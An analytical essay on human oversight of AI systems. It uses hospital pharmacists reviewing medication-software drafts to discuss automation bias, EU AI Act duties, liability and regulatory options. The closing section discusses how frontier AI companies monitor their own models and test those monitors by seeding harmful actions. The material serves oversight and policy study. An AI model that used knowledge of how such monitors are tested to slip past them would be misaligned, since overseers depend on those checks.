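Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do more harm than having none. His first objection is that people can't do the job the policies give them. His second is that if everyone believes this ineffective oversight works, it gives government agencies a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

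A pharmacist could easily be blamed for a failure they lacked the information or authority to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer in this position who approves 300 proposals a day, and applies Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone". The reviewer absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. The hospital's pharmacists have a comparable workload, reviewing up to 240 drafts in a six-hour shift.

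*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a related argument by Fink, who calls the overseer a potential "liability sponge" and warns that more oversight can mean fewer safeguards of other kinds. For example, the company might drop an automatic block on extreme doses because a pharmacist checks every order anyway. If the block had been stopping half of the harmful drafts, pharmacists would have to raise their catch rate from 80% to 90% to keep patients equally safe.

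Still, abolishing the duty would not improve the software, and it would give a hospital under financial pressure less reason to pay for 50 hours of reviewing a day and a company less reason to build a screen that makes errors visible. Green's first objection is also a claim about evidence, which varies with the task. An official who reviews a fraud-risk score may never learn whether it was right, whereas a pharmacist can compare a dose with the patient's weight and kidney results, and a hospital can measure how often she gets it right.

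Green would keep human oversight where it works. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any oversight it proposes. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The evidence requirement seems right for the medication software too. Public approval makes more sense for a welfare algorithm than for each new version of a hospital product, though the hospital could at least publish its catch rate.

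*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends fixing errors where they enter the system rather than relying on a person to catch them at the end. This is usually better when the source is known. If the software often misreads patients' weights, the company should correct that instead of training pharmacists to notice it. Pharmacists are there to catch errors whose source nobody has found yet.

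### Can the law require an unbiased pharmacist?

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The rule doesn't require overseers to be free of the bias, which would be unrealistic. But awareness may not help much, since a pharmacist can know about automation bias and still approve the 180th draft without thinking.

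Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The causes of this bias include tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and the design of the screen. The company controls the screen and the instructions, while the hospital controls most of the rest, yet the legal article that mentions the bias binds only the company. They think it plausible to read the same duty into the hospital's obligation to assign competent and trained people, to the extent that the hospital controls the causes.

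Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company cannot comply with the Act just by adding a sentence about automation bias to the manual, because the Act requires *effective* oversight and somebody therefore has to find out whether the measure works. They also warn that a company that fears being blamed for automation bias might design the software to encourage doubt, for instance by attaching a warning to every draft. The hospital would then have to deal with the extra wrong rejections, and patients would wait longer for drugs they need.

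Enforcement is even harder, because a single decision rarely shows why someone made it. A pharmacist who approves an overdose may have trusted the software too much, or she may have been ill, badly trained or distracted by a phone call. Re-creating the situation as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check the time stamps for suspiciously quick approvals.

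This is another reason for the hospital to seed errors. Sixty results a quarter for each pharmacist give an expert much more evidence than a single disaster does, though they still can't show what the pharmacist was thinking when she approved a particular order.

Courts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and two colleagues, in which hiring software selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%. But the person overseeing the software might judge the selection fair, and the provider's threshold isn't binding under EU discrimination law.

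To fix this, they propose a clause in the harmonised standards requiring companies, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI. The most demanding version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias. In 2025 they doubted that the standards bodies would want such expensive testing, and suggested a checklist verified by psychologists instead. The 2026 draft has a heading on testing for automation bias, which is encouraging, but a short clause might require very little.

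The effect on the law's scope may be just as important. For the uses in Annex III, a provider can declare that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it doesn't influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can turn this review into a formality, and that no authority checks the provider's self-assessment beforehand. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a similar view in the Commission's draft guidelines, under which adding a person doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class if that person can't overturn the output in practice.

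### Who compensates the patient?

The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it doesn't specify who must compensate a patient after an overdose. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made compensation claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, requires disclosure of evidence. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules help the patient with claims about the software, but they help less if the software worked as described and a tired pharmacist missed the error, because the patient's complaint is then about the hospital.

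*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts and the person who reviews the agent's work. In its view, a reviewer's approval doesn't transfer an organisation's legal accountability for personal data to the reviewer. By the same reasoning, the hospital shouldn't be able to defend itself against a lawsuit by saying the pharmacist was responsible.

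Companies and hospitals can divide some of this responsibility by contract. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, studies a supplier that promises to pay a fixed sum if its human backup fails. The company might, for example, also provide its own remote pharmacists to check the drafts. A hospital can't see how good they are, but a large promise would be expensive for a company with bad pharmacists, so it is evidence that the pharmacists are good.

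Let v be the loss from a failure and θ the chance that the hospital can prove the failure. The promised sum L makes the hospital whole on average only if

L ≥ v / θ

If the loss is €100,000 and the hospital can prove 80% of failures, the company has to promise at least €125,000. An AI tool built on the same model as the drafting software would miss many of the same errors. If the hospital used such a tool to look for failures and could then prove only 40% of them, the company would have to promise at least €250,000.

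But the sum can't exceed what the company can pay, and insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026. Courts may also refuse to enforce a sum far above the actual loss. If they allow only that loss, the promised payment is too small whenever some failures go unproved. English courts will enforce a larger sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted keeping human backup in good working order as such an interest. The model's numbers are calibrated rather than measured, but it explains why a contract alone may not solve the problem.

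### Four ways to approve the medication software

A regulator could handle the missing supervisor in at least four ways. The table is a proposal for matching costs and liability to what each party controls. **It does not describe current law.**

| Option | Who pays | Who is liable for a missed overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the software alone | The company pays for software tests, and each hospital for its own supervision | The hospital, unless the software, screen or instructions were defective |
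| Certify software and workplace together | The company pays for the trial with pharmacists, and the hospital for inspections and seeded errors | The hospital if it broke a condition; the company if its evidence for the conditions was wrong |
| Sell only to qualified hospitals | The company pays for the checks and loses sales, then raises its price | The company if it sold to an unqualified hospital; the hospital if its standards slipped later |
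| Refuse approval | The company loses its investment, and patients lose any benefit | The hospital, for errors in its existing way of ordering drugs |

**Certifying the software alone** is the cheapest option, and the AI Act comes close to it, though it gives the hospital separate duties. This works if deployers supervise well or if mistakes do little damage. For the medication software, the certificate would state that one draft in 500 is harmful. That would still be true at a hospital whose pharmacists catch 60% of the harmful drafts, but the hospital would harm 584 patients a year instead of the 146 that the safety case allows, assuming each harmful order affects one patient.

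Certifying the software and the workplace together covers the claim that patients care about, but the cost per order depends heavily on the size of the hospital. If inspections cost €15,000 a year, a hospital with 2,000 orders a day pays about 2 cents an order, and one with 100 orders a day pays about 41 cents. Small hospitals would need a shared inspection scheme or a simpler product.

This option also leaves a gap in compensation. Even when everything works as certified, the guarantee allows up to 146 harmful orders a year, and those patients still need help though perhaps neither side did anything wrong. If each harmful order costs €5,000 on average, a fund that collected €1 per order would cover them all, and the company and the hospital could split the contribution.

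Selling only to qualified hospitals prevents the worst mismatches between the software and the hospitals supervising it. American law restricts prescription devices in a similar way, but requires only a general professional licence. If the software costs €20 million to develop and 1,000 hospitals buy it, each has to contribute €20,000. If only 400 qualify, each has to contribute €50,000. The company would then have a strong reason to make the software easier to supervise, but also a reason to be generous about who qualifies, so an independent body should make that decision.

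It seems best to restrict sales of software that can kill people and then keep inspecting the workplaces that use it, because a hospital's standards can slip after delivery. Neither measure suits an insulin pump for home use, because inspectors can't visit every user's home.

A regulator should refuse approval if no realistic supervisor could make the system safe enough. Suppose an early version drafts a harmful order once in 50. To keep harm to one order in 5,000, pharmacists would have to catch 99% of the errors, but the company's trial supports only 91%. At that rate, about one order in 556 would do harm. Writing "pharmacists must catch 99%" in the instructions would shift the blame to the pharmacists without making the system safer.

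A regulator should also compare the product with what hospitals do now. Suppose doctors working without the software harm one patient in 1,000 orders, while the software and its pharmacists together would harm one in 2,500. The product misses the promised limit of one in 5,000, but in a hospital with 2,000 orders a day, refusing it would mean two harmful orders a day instead of 0.8. It might be better to approve the product with the weaker promise stated openly.

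### When the maker is also the supervisor

A frontier AI company that uses its strongest model internally is both the provider and the deployer. Its own staff and automated monitors supervise the model, so it can't blame a customer for bad supervision, but it also has no customer who might ask how good the supervision is. The same managers decide how much to spend on supervision and how soon they need the model.

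In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

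These measures resemble several of the options for the hospital. Outside testing can examine only the model. Evaluators inside the company could also examine the workplace, for example by checking whether staff read the monitors' alerts and whether anyone can stop a model mid-task. The power to block training is a form of refusal. If the law or the evaluators required it, a company could use the waiting period to plant harmful actions among the new model's real ones and count how many its staff and monitors catch.
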